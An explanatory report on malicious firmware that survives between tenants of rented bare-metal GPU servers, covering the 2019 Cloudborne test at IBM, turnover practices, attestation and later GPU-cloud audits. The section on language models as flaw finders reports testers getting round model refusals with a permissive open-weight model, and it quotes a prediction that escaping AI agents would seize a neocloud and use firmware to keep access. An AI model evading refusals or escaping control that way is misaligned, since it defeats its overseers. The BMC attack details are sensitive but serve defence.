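# Firmware that persists between tenants of rented bare-metal GPU servers

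## What a tenant controls on a rented server, and what the provider keeps

In bare-metal rental, a cloud customer, or tenant, rents a whole physical server. More commonly, a cloud provider runs a hypervisor, software that divides one server into several virtual machines, and rents those out. A bare-metal server has no provider hypervisor, and the tenant has administrator rights over the host, meaning the main processors, memory and operating system. When the tenant returns the server, the provider prepares it and rents it to someone else.

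That preparation usually includes installing a fresh operating system, but this leaves the firmware unchanged. Firmware is software stored in a component's own permanent memory, and it runs before or beneath the operating system. Malicious code that one tenant places there (an implant) can still be running when the next tenant arrives. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), a white paper from a firmware-security company, describes the rented machine as second-, third- or nth-hand hardware, which may pass through dozens of "owners" with direct control over it.

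### Who rents bare metal, and why

Much of the AI industry rents its GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation, from specialist providers called neoclouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the customers. Some neoclouds offer bare metal and some don't. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating of 84 providers, lists CoreWeave and Oracle as bare-metal providers and Nebius and Crusoe as virtual-machine providers.

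Speed is a weaker argument for bare metal than it used to be, because Nebius's virtual machines matched bare-metal performance in the same analysts' tests. Control and isolation now matter more. Lambda, a neocloud that now offers bare metal on NVIDIA's current rack-scale systems, reports that frontier labs want predictable hardware and direct control of firmware, and that companies serving models on sensitive data want no extra software layer beneath their own. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for data-centre operators, rates bare metal as the best isolation a single server can offer, because it removes other customers from the machine and sharply reduces the operator's access. Bare metal is also the most expensive option, partly because the operator has to clean the whole machine between customers.

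Bare metal isolates a lab from people who would otherwise use the server at the same time. But it increases the risk from previous tenants, because they had the same direct access to the hardware that the lab is paying for.

Turnover is everything the provider does between one tenant's release of a server and the next tenant's use of it. How often it happens depends on the contract. In 2025, Nanos and colleagues compared terms ranging from one month to three years, as well as on-demand rental. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe memory, erase local drives and make sure the firmware on every device is in a known good state.

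NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how NICo, the company's open-source software for running fleets of bare-metal servers, cleans up a server after a tenant releases it. NICo reboots the machine into a temporary system run by the provider, moves its network connections back to the provider's side, erases the drives, checks the hardware inventory and returns the server to the pool. The operator also confirms that firmware versions match the site's approved default. The document lists reflashing, which means overwriting the stored firmware with a known image, only as an additional manual step for sites whose policy requires it. A version check is weaker evidence than a reflash because the version number may come from the suspect firmware itself.

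### Several computers in one chassis

The DGX B300 is a current GPU server. NVIDIA lists its main parts as two Intel Xeon processors with 2 TB of memory, eight GPUs, eight network cards for traffic within the cluster, two DPUs, ten solid-state drives and a BMC. Each DPU is a complete computer, and so is the BMC.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer, on the motherboard or its own module, that the provider uses to manage the server remotely. In *Lights Out*, an August 2026 survey of these controllers, Moore stresses that they are independent, each with its own processor, memory, flash storage, Linux system and user accounts. A BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any host firmware runs, and keeps running after the host shuts down. The DGX B300, for example, needs three working power supplies to boot, and with fewer, only the BMC starts.

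A DPU, or data processing unit, is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. NVIDIA's model is BlueField, and every CoreWeave server has one, according to CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next*. The provider uses the DPU to keep tenants' networks separate, which the hypervisor would otherwise do.

The host also has its own UEFI firmware, which starts the main processors and loads the operating system. UEFI runs on hardware that the tenant controls, but the provider normally manages the firmware.

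The table gives the division of control in a well-configured rental, following Lambda's product and the design of NICo.

| Part | What it does | Who administers it during the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors, memory, operating system | Run the tenant's software | Tenant |
| GPUs | AI computation | Tenant |
| Drives | Local storage | Tenant, until the provider erases them at turnover |
| UEFI | Starts the host and loads the operating system | Provider, which can lock it against changes |
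| BMC | Remote management | Provider |
| DPU | Networking, storage, separation of tenants | Provider, if it has shut the host out |
| Cluster network cards | Traffic between GPUs in different servers | Traditionally software on the host |

The last row is changing under NVIDIA's Astra design, which moves control of the cluster network cards from the host to the new BlueField-4 DPU so that even a bare-metal tenant cannot tamper with the network's configuration.

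The "if" in the DPU row matters because BlueField DPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, ship in a mode that trusts the host administrator to manage the card, including updating its firmware. This suits a company running its own data centre. In a bare-metal rental, however, the host administrator is the tenant, so the default trusts the party the provider means to keep out, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The provider has to switch the card into zero-trust mode, which can block firmware updates and other management from the host. In early tests on a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server with the host's path to the DPU still open.

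The provider gives up some access in return. NVIDIA's *Operational Principles* states that NICo requires no software inside the tenant's operating system and does not re-enter the host during the rental. It monitors the machine only through the BMC and the DPU. Frontier labs ask for such limits, and Nanos and colleagues report that these labs generally give the operator at most read-only access to their systems.

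The provider still keeps considerable control over a rented server. According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, NICo stays permanently connected to each server's text console through the BMC and logs the output, so the provider has a copy of anything sensitive that a tenant's system prints there.

### Why firmware outlives a reinstall

Reinstalling an operating system writes new data to a drive. It doesn't write to the separate flash chip where, as Moore notes, the BMC's firmware is stored, along with its settings and user accounts. Replacing the drive removes its data and firmware but leaves every other component unchanged. Cutting the power stops the BMC, but the flash chip keeps its contents, so the same code runs again when power returns.

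A tenant can leave more behind on a server with a DPU, because the card holds an entire operating system as well as firmware. Nanos and colleagues observe that if a provider reinstalls only the host, the next customer gets the DPU in whatever state the previous customer left it. They recommend reinstalling and reflashing the DPU between users too.

### How the host and the BMC reach each other

Administrators can manage a server in two ways. Out-of-band management uses the BMC and its separate network, and works even when the host is off. In-band management uses software on the host, which sends commands to the BMC over a connection inside the machine.

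The in-band route traditionally requires no password because the standard behind it, IPMI, provides no method of authentication on these internal channels. Eclypsium explains that the BMC therefore accepts management commands from any sufficiently privileged program on the host. Moore found that in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC system, such commands run with full administrator privilege by default, which is enough to create accounts or update the firmware. This did little harm on a server with a single owner, because anyone with administrator rights on the host was presumably entitled to manage the machine, but a tenant has those rights for only a few months before leaving.

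The one remaining barrier is a cryptographic signature check, which the BMC may run before it accepts new firmware. According to Eclypsium's paper, some BMCs omit this check, and flaws in others let an attacker bypass it.

A BMC can also control the host by turning it on and off, acting as its keyboard and screen, and choosing what it boots from. On some Dell servers, as Moore describes, a documented feature makes the host run code from the BMC at every start, before any operating system loads.

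A BMC's access to host memory varies more between controllers. Eclypsium says a BMC can read the host's memory at any time. Moore's later and more detailed account supports this for one older Hewlett Packard Enterprise controller, which has a 16 MB window onto host memory. Reading host memory is harder on the widely used ASPEED controllers, and the host's memory-protection settings can prevent it. A compromised BMC therefore always threatens the next tenant's boot process and sometimes the contents of memory, which on an AI server may include model weights.

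A tenant can change the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC) from the host and then release the server, leaving the altered BMC with power over whatever the next tenant installs. Eclypsium, which named this vulnerability Cloudborne, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware of a server on IBM's cloud and found that it survived turnover. Providers can block this route by disabling the host's in-band access to the BMC entirely, as NICo does, according to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*.

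### Terms for checking firmware

Firmware checks start from a root of trust, a component that the checker assumes behaves correctly and uses to check other components. If that assumption is wrong, those checks are unreliable.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of code checks that the next is signed by an accepted key before running it. An old version with known flaws will still pass if its signature is valid and nobody has revoked it.

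In measured boot, the server records a cryptographic hash of each piece of code before running it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Measured boot doesn't stop any code from running, but NVIDIA recommends using it alongside secure boot because the record can expose an intruder who has obtained a signing key.

The trusted platform module (TPM) is the chip that stores those measurements and signs reports of them. Lambda's bare-metal tenants have direct access to it.

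In attestation, a remote party checks such a signed report. The checker sends a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new, then compares the returned hashes with reference values, which are the hashes that genuine firmware of the approved version should produce.

A report from the host's TPM covers what the host's processors ran. It does not automatically cover the BMC or the DPU, so NVIDIA wants secure and measured boot on every processor that runs an operating system. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (2019) describes the same gap in its research design, Bolted, which does not protect against altered firmware in processors that the main CPU cannot reach.

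### An earlier tenant or the provider

A tenant taking delivery of a server needs to know whether an earlier tenant altered it and whether the provider itself can be trusted. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019), a fuller account of Bolted, lists both dangers. A previous tenant may have infected the firmware by exploiting a bug, or someone inside the provider may have changed it without authorisation. The altered firmware could be identical in both cases, but different evidence is needed to rule out each one.

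When the threat is an earlier tenant, the provider and the current tenant have the same interest, because the provider doesn't want implants in its fleet either. The provider's records, such as a log of the reflash, a list of approved versions, or an attestation result checked against its own reference values, are therefore some evidence that the firmware is clean. The strength of that evidence depends on the provider's competence.

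The same records prove very little against the provider, because whoever tampered with the server may also have written them. The tenant needs evidence that the provider cannot forge. Bolted lets the tenant run the attestation service. It also uses open-source firmware that compiles to the same file every time, so a tenant can build it from the source code and work out the correct hash independently. According to Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues, however, providers often cannot replace the manufacturer's firmware. The provider then has to supply the reference values for that part of the start-up, so the tenant still partly depends on the provider.

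Even in this design, the tenant must trust the provider to guard the building, because attacks by someone with physical access to the machine are out of scope. The design also assumes that the provider divides duties among its staff so that no single insider can both reflash the servers and change the published hashes. This is a reasonable precaution against a rogue employee, but it doesn't protect the tenant from a provider that is hostile as an organisation or acting under government orders.

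Confidential computing aims to further reduce how much a tenant has to trust the provider. In a design from NVIDIA, a separate service releases the key to an encrypted AI model only after attestation shows that a protected area of the hardware is secure.

The two concerns also conflict. Eclypsium advised customers to inspect the firmware of a newly acquired server and to consider reflashing it themselves. If the provider has closed the in-band channel and put the DPU in zero-trust mode, a tenant cannot do either for the BMC or the DPU, because the restrictions that blocked the previous tenant's access also apply to the new one. Unless those components can produce their own attestation reports, the tenant must rely on the provider's account of what they contain.

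## The 2019 Cloudborne experiment

In February 2019, Eclypsium published its Cloudborne test, in which a harmless change to a BMC's firmware survived turnover between tenants at IBM. IBM had announced a stricter turnover procedure the day before.

### Warnings before 2019

Engineers had described the danger years earlier. In May 2013, Bartels (2013) posted *Using openstack to manage dedicated servers in a service provider setting* to the mailing list of OpenStack, a widely used open-source cloud system. The post set out a plan to rent whole machines to technology startups. Robert Collins, an engineer at HP's cloud business, strongly advised against using OpenStack for this. He wrote that an earlier tenant could put hostile firmware into any device with memory that software can rewrite, and that OpenStack had no defence against it. Collins suggested renting out virtual machines as large as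 the whole server, which would keep a hypervisor between the tenant and the firmware. Bartels had already dropped that idea because the startups couldn't get reliable performance measurements through an extra layer of software.

Bartels then asked whether it would be enough to reflash the BIOS, the older name for the firmware that starts the host, between tenants. Collins thought it wouldn't be, unless the provider used separate hardware to reflash every rewritable chip in the machine. In the same thread, Stanley (2013) added that many hosting companies, possibly all, did little more between tenants than wipe the disks and run a routine BIOS upgrade. Stanley said some had considered the risk and accepted it, but many didn't know about it. These claims were one engineer's impression of the industry, not survey results.

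The question came up again at OpenStack's conference in May 2014. *Multi-Tenant Bare Metal Provisioning with Ironic* (Haering, 2014) described how the hosting company Rackspace was adapting OpenStack's bare-metal software for many separate customers. Several people in the audience asked how a provider could detect or prevent a tenant from reflashing the firmware, according to *Server Security*, the blog of the company PrivateCore. PrivateCore's founder, Oded Horovitz, recommended using the TPM to check firmware that runs on the main processors. He had no comparable answer for the firmware in other devices, and advised designing systems to assume those devices are malicious.

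The security firm Rapid7 had looked at bare-metal clouds some years before Eclypsium and got similar results, its former chief research officer HD Moore told Sheridan (2019, *'Cloudborne'*). The Rapid7 team did not publish them because it saw no public benefit in exposing one provider's insecure process.

Researchers had also begun to publish defences. *BMCArmor* (2017), a conference paper that Eclypsium later credited as closely related work, describes the attacks a bare-metal tenant could carry out and proposes a very thin hypervisor. The hypervisor leaves the hardware unvirtualised and only blocks access to the memory that holds firmware and settings. In the paper's experiments, it protected the hardware with little loss of speed. But it puts the provider's software back beneath the tenant's, which some bare-metal customers pay to avoid.

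McMillan and King (2018) addressed the same problem from the provider's side in *Securing Bare Metal Hardware at Scale*, a talk at the ShmooCon security conference in January 2018. Eclypsium singled out the talk for its treatment of the recovery process that providers should follow when a customer returns a server. They gave a talk of the same title in Portland later that year. In Firmware Security's *Securing Bare Metal Hardware at Scale* (2019), a blogger praised it and called the solution fairly complete but workable only for large fleets of fairly similar servers.

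MaisonBisson's *Bare metal clouds are hard* (2019) described Eclypsium's results as a solid demonstration of a risk that "everybody knew about". Eclypsium added a documented result at a named provider.

### How Eclypsium ran the test

Eclypsium chose SoftLayer mainly for convenience. SoftLayer, a hosting company that IBM bought in 2013 and later merged into IBM Cloud, offered bare-metal servers in most of its 35 data centres. The researchers then noticed that some of its servers came from Supermicro, a manufacturer whose BMCs they had already studied.

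That earlier study, Eclypsium's *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems*, had found that Supermicro's BMC code accepted and stored new firmware without checking for a valid cryptographic signature. Such a check would have rejected firmware with even one bit changed. Supermicro now reports that its systems from the 12th generation onwards verify signatures during installation.

The rented server took about 45 minutes to become available. The researchers confirmed that its BMC was running the latest firmware Supermicro offered, and recorded the chassis and product serial numbers so they could recognise the machine later. They copied the BMC's firmware and flipped a single bit in a comment in one of its text files. The BMC ignores comments, so the change marked the firmware without affecting how the controller worked. They then installed the altered copy and created an extra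 BMC user with administrator access.

Eclypsium said that any customer could have made the same firmware change, and SecurityWeek reported that the researchers did not need to exploit a vulnerability. IBM (2019) confirmed in its notice that bare-metal customers had access to the BMC as part of the product.

The researchers then released the server, which started IBM's turnover process, and placed several new orders from a different account. From one of these orders, they received a machine with the same chassis serial number.

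Eclypsium had made it easier to get the same server back by choosing a data centre that seemed to have only a small supply of that type. A customer orders a type of machine, and the provider decides which one to hand over. If the provider picks at random, a customer who rents five identical machines has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the one just released when ten are free, and a 1 in 200 chance when a thousand are free. Eclypsium did not publish the size of the pool or the number of orders it placed.

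The researchers had to recover the same server to inspect it, but a real attacker would only need another customer to rent it. Reaching a chosen victim is harder, because the attacker has to guess which pool the victim's servers will come from. The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware* (2019) suggested that a group of attackers might watch a specific cloud service in this way. Large tenants are easier to reach. If one server in a pool of 1,000 has been altered, an AI lab that rents 900 of them has a 90% chance of receiving it.

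### What survived turnover

Eclypsium checked four things on the returned server.

| Item | State after turnover | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Added BMC user | Gone | IBM's process had cleaned up the BMC's accounts |
| Changed bit in the BMC firmware | Still there | IBM had not reflashed the BMC |
| BMC logs | Still there | A new customer could learn something of what the previous one had done |
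| BMC root password | Unchanged | An earlier tenant who knew it could more easily take control later |

Something in IBM's turnover process had removed the user account, so IBM had not forgotten about the BMC. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it resets the BMC between customers and still leave the previous tenant's firmware running on it.

A version check would not have detected the change either, because the server was already on the latest version before the test and flipping a bit in a comment does not alter the version number. Comparing a hash of the stored firmware with a reference value would have detected it, if the provider had a trustworthy way to read the firmware. In its notice, IBM promised to reflash all BMCs, "including those that are already reporting up-to-date firmware". This wording suggests that the old process had skipped controllers that reported the right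 version, though IBM did not describe that process.

### How far the result goes

The test showed that IBM did not reflash the BMC on one server between one rental and the next. The cause was probably a gap in a standard procedure, which would have affected other servers of the same type, but Eclypsium reported on only that server and did not estimate how common the problem was across IBM's fleet. IBM said the problem affected "some system models".

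The researchers also did not build a working implant for the test. The comment they altered does nothing, whereas real malicious firmware would have had to behave normally enough during turnover for IBM's process to finish. That would not have been very difficult, because the BMC would have accepted a harmful image as readily as a harmless one. In December 2018, Eclypsium had separately shown that an attacker could permanently disable a server through its BMC. The researchers did not test the other possible hiding places they named, such as the UEFI, drives and network adapters.

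No customer was harmed. Tech Monitor wrote that a new client was using the server when Eclypsium regained access, but Eclypsium reported that it was that client itself, renting under its second account. Other retellings are also less precise than the original. In a later article, *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI*, Eclypsium wrote that the researchers had shown how to implant malicious code through bit flips or additional user accounts. The bit they flipped was harmless, and IBM's process deleted the user account they added. One news site linked Cloudborne to a Bloomberg story about tiny spy chips on server motherboards, but MaisonBisson pointed out that Eclypsium had reported nothing of the kind.

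Eclypsium said many providers had the same problem. John Loucaides, its vice-president of engineering, argued in ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn't Limited to IBM* that if a company with IBM's resources had missed it, smaller ones probably had too. Eclypsium sells firmware security, as The Register noted, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Stanley, who had no obvious commercial interest, had described the same habits across the hosting industry six years earlier, and IBM also called the flaw a potential industry-wide problem. It's reasonable to believe that IBM was not alone in 2019, but Eclypsium tested only one provider, so the number of others with the same gap is unknown.

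### Six months of disclosure

Eclypsium first wrote to IBM on 6 September 2018, the day it published its study of Supermicro's updates. IBM's vulnerability team acknowledged the message four days later. Eclypsium followed up three times over the next five weeks. On 18 October, IBM asked Eclypsium to resubmit the report through two web forms, which it did immediately.

In mid-November Eclypsium sent further details for IBM's cloud division and warned that it planned to publish in early December. It recorded no response. In January 2019 it notified CERT and ICASI, which help companies coordinate their handling of security flaws, and on 20 February it gave IBM the final draft. IBM published its notice on 25 February, 172 days after the first message, and Eclypsium published the next day.

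IBM had been working on the problem in the meantime without telling Eclypsium, according to SecurityWeek. An IBM spokesperson thanked the researchers for bringing the issue to the industry's attention.

### "Low" or 9.3 out of 10

IBM's security team classified the flaw as low severity, according to Barth's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Threatpost reported both ratings.

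The 9.3 score comes from version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number. Eclypsium answered that the attacker works from the machine itself, that the attack is easy, and that it requires no existing privileges and no action by the victim. It also answered that the damage spreads beyond the faulty component and that the attacker can read data, alter it and put the server out of use.

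The privileges rating is debatable. An attacker normally needs administrator rights to reach the BMC from the host, but anyone who rents the server gets them. Changing the rating to "high privileges required" gives a score of 8.2. Also rating the attack as difficult, which was IBM's view, lowers the score to 7.5. That is still "high" in CVSS, where the "low" band ends at 3.9.

IBM argued first that a BMC has little processing power and memory, which makes such attacks difficult. This limits what an implant can compute on the controller, but an attacker can use the host's processor and memory instead. HD Moore told Sheridan that the most straightforward attack uses the BMC's remote-control features, including booting the server from remote media, to take over the operating system and read the customer's drives. Eclypsium similarly replied that the BMC is less powerful than the host but more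 privileged, because it manages the host. It also claimed that the BMC has continual access to host memory, which is true of only some controllers.

IBM's network design was a better point in its favour. Each customer's BMCs sat on a private network, separate from the BMCs of other customers and of unrented machines. This should have stopped a former tenant from logging in to the next tenant's BMC with the old root password, and made it harder to send commands to an implant. It would not have stopped an implant that acted on the host by itself. Eclypsium added that a BMC can send data to outside networks and might reconfigure the host's network connection to do so.

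IBM also said it had found no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it did not describe how it had checked. Its turnover process had left altered firmware in place on at least one server, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no one exploited the flaw.

Eclypsium and IBM were partly rating different things. Eclypsium scored the flaw as the researchers had found it. IBM's communications director for cloud, Faye Abloeser, told ITPro Today that the potential impact on customers was low given the difficulty of the attack and the steps IBM had already taken. "Low" may be a fair estimate of the risk that remained after a fix, but it is hard to defend for the flaw before the fix, since a customer could change the BMC's firmware with ordinary tools and IBM would pass the machine on to another customer.

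### IBM's remedy

IBM announced that it would reflash every BMC with factory firmware before giving the server to another customer, erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords. These steps covered everything Eclypsium had found left behind.

It is less clear whether IBM was already using the new procedure. Eclypsium had seen no sign of it as late as 16 February. It told SecurityWeek that its change was still on the test server on 25 February, the day of IBM's notice, and told Tech Monitor that it still had access on the morning of the 26th. These statements prove little unless the server had gone through another turnover in the meantime. IBM had promised to reflash machines before they went to a new customer, so a server that Eclypsium was still renting would have kept its altered firmware either way.

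*IBM Cloud vulnerability allows for backdoor on bare metal servers* (Vergara, 2019), an article on a University of Hawaiʻi site, says that Eclypsium rented the same machine a third time on the day of IBM's announcement and found the bit still flipped. If so, the fix had not reached that server. But Vergara lists Eclypsium's published timeline and SecurityWeek's report as sources, and neither includes a third rental. In its published response, Eclypsium said it was relieved that IBM "appears to be mitigating the issue".

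HD Moore considered the remedy a good start but incomplete, even when carried out as promised. On these servers, the BMC's existing firmware handles its own replacement, so malicious firmware can interfere with the update and hide the interference. Collins had made much the same objection to Bartels in 2013. Loucaides accepted that an implant could misreport its version number and whether a new installation had succeeded, but thought this was harder for an attacker to do.

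## How serious the risk is now: tests and attacks since 2019

Cloudborne involved one server at one provider. Researchers have since tested many more providers, most of them GPU clouds, and found that tenants can still reach the BMC or DPU on some rented servers. However, most of the faults they reported were poorly separated networks rather than firmware that persisted between tenants.

### Tests on rented GPU servers

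Researchers have tested GPU clouds from a customer's position in three sets of tests. *Metal-as-a-Disservice* (Demirkapi, 2025), a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, described attacks on bare-metal clouds used for machine learning. Nanos and colleagues tested GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. *Too Close to the Metal* (Katchinskiy and Kadkoda, 2026), a talk at the CODE BLUE security conference, reported what the security company Lava found from the internet and from inside servers it rented.

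The table separates firmware findings from other isolation failures because altered firmware stays on the machine after the attacker has left. A network fault lets tenants attack each other while both are renting, and the provider can end it by correcting the configuration.

| Test | Findings about firmware | Other isolation failures | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirkapi | Persistent implants | Hijacked installation of servers, intercepted network data | Not stated |
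| Nanos and colleagues | BMC networks open to tenants, at least one DPU reachable from the host | Cluster networks, storage, dashboards, containers | 32 clusters at 25 providers |
| Katchinskiy and Kadkoda | Tenant access to the server's own BMC | Cluster network, shared storage, internal name service | Not stated |

Demirkapi's talk has the most direct evidence on firmware. According to an AI-written review of the talk, he rented GPUs from specialist providers and demonstrated persistence in UEFI, a takeover of the BMC, and backdoors in the firmware of plug-in cards that survived a reinstall. The review also describes a way for one tenant to run code on another's server, but that attack exploited an unencrypted network connection used to install operating systems.

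Showing that an implant survives a reinstall reproduces only part of what Eclypsium showed in 2019, because a provider that reflashes every component between tenants would still remove the implant. To show that a provider misses it, a tester has to release the server, rent it again and check whether the implant is still there. Neither the talk's abstract nor the review mentions that step, and the abstract names no providers.

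In the largest test, Nanos and colleagues audited each cluster's software versions and settings from the customer's side, looking only for publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. On one cluster, a query to the InfiniBand network, which links GPU servers, returned 532 host names and endpoints, including other customers'. Another provider's monitoring system used an access key that could read every tenant's logs, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, the testers combined several faults to run code in a second tenant's environment, which they also controlled.

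None of those three attacks involved firmware. The analysts do list one common design fault that creates the condition an implant needs to survive. Some providers reuse machines between tenants without reinstalling firmware and operating systems, because they have no automated way to do so. But the analysts did not test whether a planted firmware change survives turnover, and they don't say how many of the 25 providers had each fault.

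The sample has other limits. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counted 323 providers in the market, so the intensive tests covered about 8% of them. The analysts focused on managed clusters, where the provider also runs the software that schedules work, and gave lighter tests to companies that offer only bare metal. The providers also knew who would examine the machines they supplied, which could have made the results better or worse than under normal service. One provider blamed a missing network key on its rush to deliver the cluster.

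The providers fixed the faults or confirmed in writing that they were fixing them. The results describe GPU clouds as they were in mid-2026, and some are now safer.

Lava's most relevant finding is that a paying tenant could reach the server's BMC. Eclypsium started with the same access at IBM. Whether a tenant could then leave altered firmware for the next one depends on whether the BMC accepts it and whether the provider reflashes the BMC between tenants. Katchinskiy and Kadkoda make no claim about either in their abstract.

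### From an open network to altered firmware

A tenant who can reach the provider's BMC network can attack the BMCs of servers that other customers are using, or of idle servers between customers, without waiting for turnover. Weak network isolation therefore makes firmware less secure, although it needs a different repair from firmware that persists between tenants.

Passwords give weak protection on such a network. The IPMI 2.0 standard requires a BMC to send a value derived from the account's password before the user has logged in, and an attacker can test guesses against that value offline. Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet, and 24,650 of them sent this value, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). BTW Media notes that the flaw has been public since 2013 and that Lava measured how common it still was in a single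 scan.

Two of the exposed BMCs belonged to a US provider of bare-metal GPU servers. Both still had passwords in the factory format of ten capital letters. That format allows about 141 trillion combinations, but eight GPUs, the number in a typical rented GPU server, could try them all in roughly an hour. Lava's researchers stopped after recovering the passwords, and the provider closed the exposure. According to Help Net Security, a BMC login also gives access to firmware updates.

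A provider's own management software can open another route to a server's BMC. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025*, a security advisory from July 2026, describes a flaw in Ironic, OpenStack's software for installing bare-metal servers. The flaw let a user with permission to deploy a server directly through Ironic send commands to that server's BMC. Blocking the in-band channel on the host would not have stopped this, because the commands came from the provider's side. The flaw matters only where customers can deploy servers directly through Ironic.

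Some exposed systems provide little evidence about firmware. Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing GPU monitoring data on the internet, covering over 12,000 GPUs (Markovic, 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*). The data could help an attacker choose a target, since it shows which GPUs a server has and how busy they are, but it doesn't give control of the server. Customers had set up some of the exposed services themselves, including all 71 of the exposed GPU monitors at Voltage Park, a GPU cloud.

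### New flaws in BMC firmware

How well a BMC resists attack matters if a tenant can reach it. In 2026, Moore, who founded the network-security company runZero, examined the firmware of BMCs and similar management devices. The work produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Moore rated 9 of the findings critical and 14 high.

Most of the findings require a valid login, which may be no obstacle on a rented server with an open in-band channel. Moore also found four chains of flaws in three vendors' software that give administrator access to an attacker with only a network connection.

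On some Supermicro, H3C and Dell systems, an administrator could install a lasting implant or replace the keys that the BMC uses to verify firmware, according to TechSpot. Moore also describes a weakness that an attacker can exploit without changing the firmware. The affected BMCs restore saved settings without checking that they are authentic, so an attacker can plant code there that runs at start-up and survives a reset. Moore rated this flaw only medium, but a provider that compares the firmware with a reference value between tenants, and ignores the stored settings, would not notice the code.

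GPU servers use some of the affected software. Many of the flaws are in OpenBMC and products based on it, and TechSpot lists NVIDIA as one of the makers of those products. Moore's slides also list NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU among the platforms examined. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass its login and raise their privileges. The company is withholding technical details about other products until the manufacturers have had time to respond.

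*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's security researchers, reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and nine working exploits.

Moore then measured how many devices in use have such flaws, using one scan of the public internet and another of an anonymised sample of internal company networks.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
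|---|---|---|
| Management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easily attacked without a login, using flaws known earlier | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Easily attacked without a login, including the new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

These figures come from the exposure tables in Moore's Black Hat slides. Other versions of the work use different totals. In Moore's DEF CON slides, 21% of devices on the internet and 30% on internal networks are easily attacked, in a count that includes default and weak passwords. TechSpot reports that 54% of about 86,000 BMCs on the internet had at least one critical flaw. These percentages are not interchangeable because the populations and definitions differ.

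The public figure of 22.9% also understates the problem among real devices. About 27,800 of the addresses that answered were decoys set up to attract attackers. Moore's scanner did not test them for flaws but included them in the total. Without them, the figure rises to roughly 29%, almost the same as on internal networks.

The scans covered servers in general, so neither gives a rate for GPU clouds. The internal figure is the closer comparison, since a malicious tenant already has access to a server inside the provider's building. But a company's internal network may have weaker or stronger separation than a cloud's, depending on how well the cloud is run.

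### Language models as flaw finders

Moore's method may matter as much as the number of flaws it found. From 1 July to 2 August 2026, Moore used language models to study 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, which took 38 billion tokens (units of text). Half of the tokens went to measuring how widespread the flaws were, and only 6% to developing exploits. Before this work, by Moore's count, researchers had published just one new flaw in the IPMI protocol layer since 2013.

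The models were useful but inconsistent. Moore gave eight of them the same piece of HPE firmware and compared their answers with twelve entries that had been checked line by line. Six entries were found by all eight models, and two were found by only one model each. Most leads proved wrong when tested, so Moore ran several models on the same code and tried the remaining leads on emulated or real hardware.

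An attacker could follow a similar process, and refusals by commercial models are only a partial obstacle. Nanos and colleagues report that leading commercial models often refused to help them build demonstrations of known flaws, so they turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those models sometimes refused too, but one was generally more permissive.

The attacker might also be an AI system. After the SemiAnalysis tests, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the next AI agents to escape control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, in a post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce. Firmware could help such an agent keep its access after losing a rented server.

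### Attacks on BMCs outside the laboratory

Attackers already exploit BMCs. The best-documented recent case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, firmware that runs on many manufacturers' BMCs. It lets a remote attacker bypass the login of Redfish, the newer management interface meant to replace IPMI. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) assessed that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw (GCVE, 2025). CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected component.

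The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. Goodin (2025) reported CISA's warning that hackers were using it in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited.

Attackers had used BMCs before then. Moore's history of the subject includes JungleSec, a ransomware campaign from 2018, and iLOBleed, an implant discovered in HPE controllers in 2021. Help Net Security reports that Lava has since found a ransom note on the login page of an exposed HPE controller. Someone had clearly gained enough access to edit the page, but nobody has confirmed the note's claim that the server's data was encrypted. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes newer flaws that could make an implant very hard to remove.

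These cases show that attackers are willing to target BMCs and can leave working implants in them, but not that anyone has used a rented server to infect the next customer. An attacker who breaks into a company's BMC already has a victim, whereas an attacker on a bare-metal cloud has to pay for a server, leave an implant in it and hope that the server later goes to a customer worth attacking.

### No confirmed case between tenants

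The tests, scans and incident reports described here include no confirmed case of a malicious implant passing from one cloud tenant to another; Cloudborne was a harmless test.

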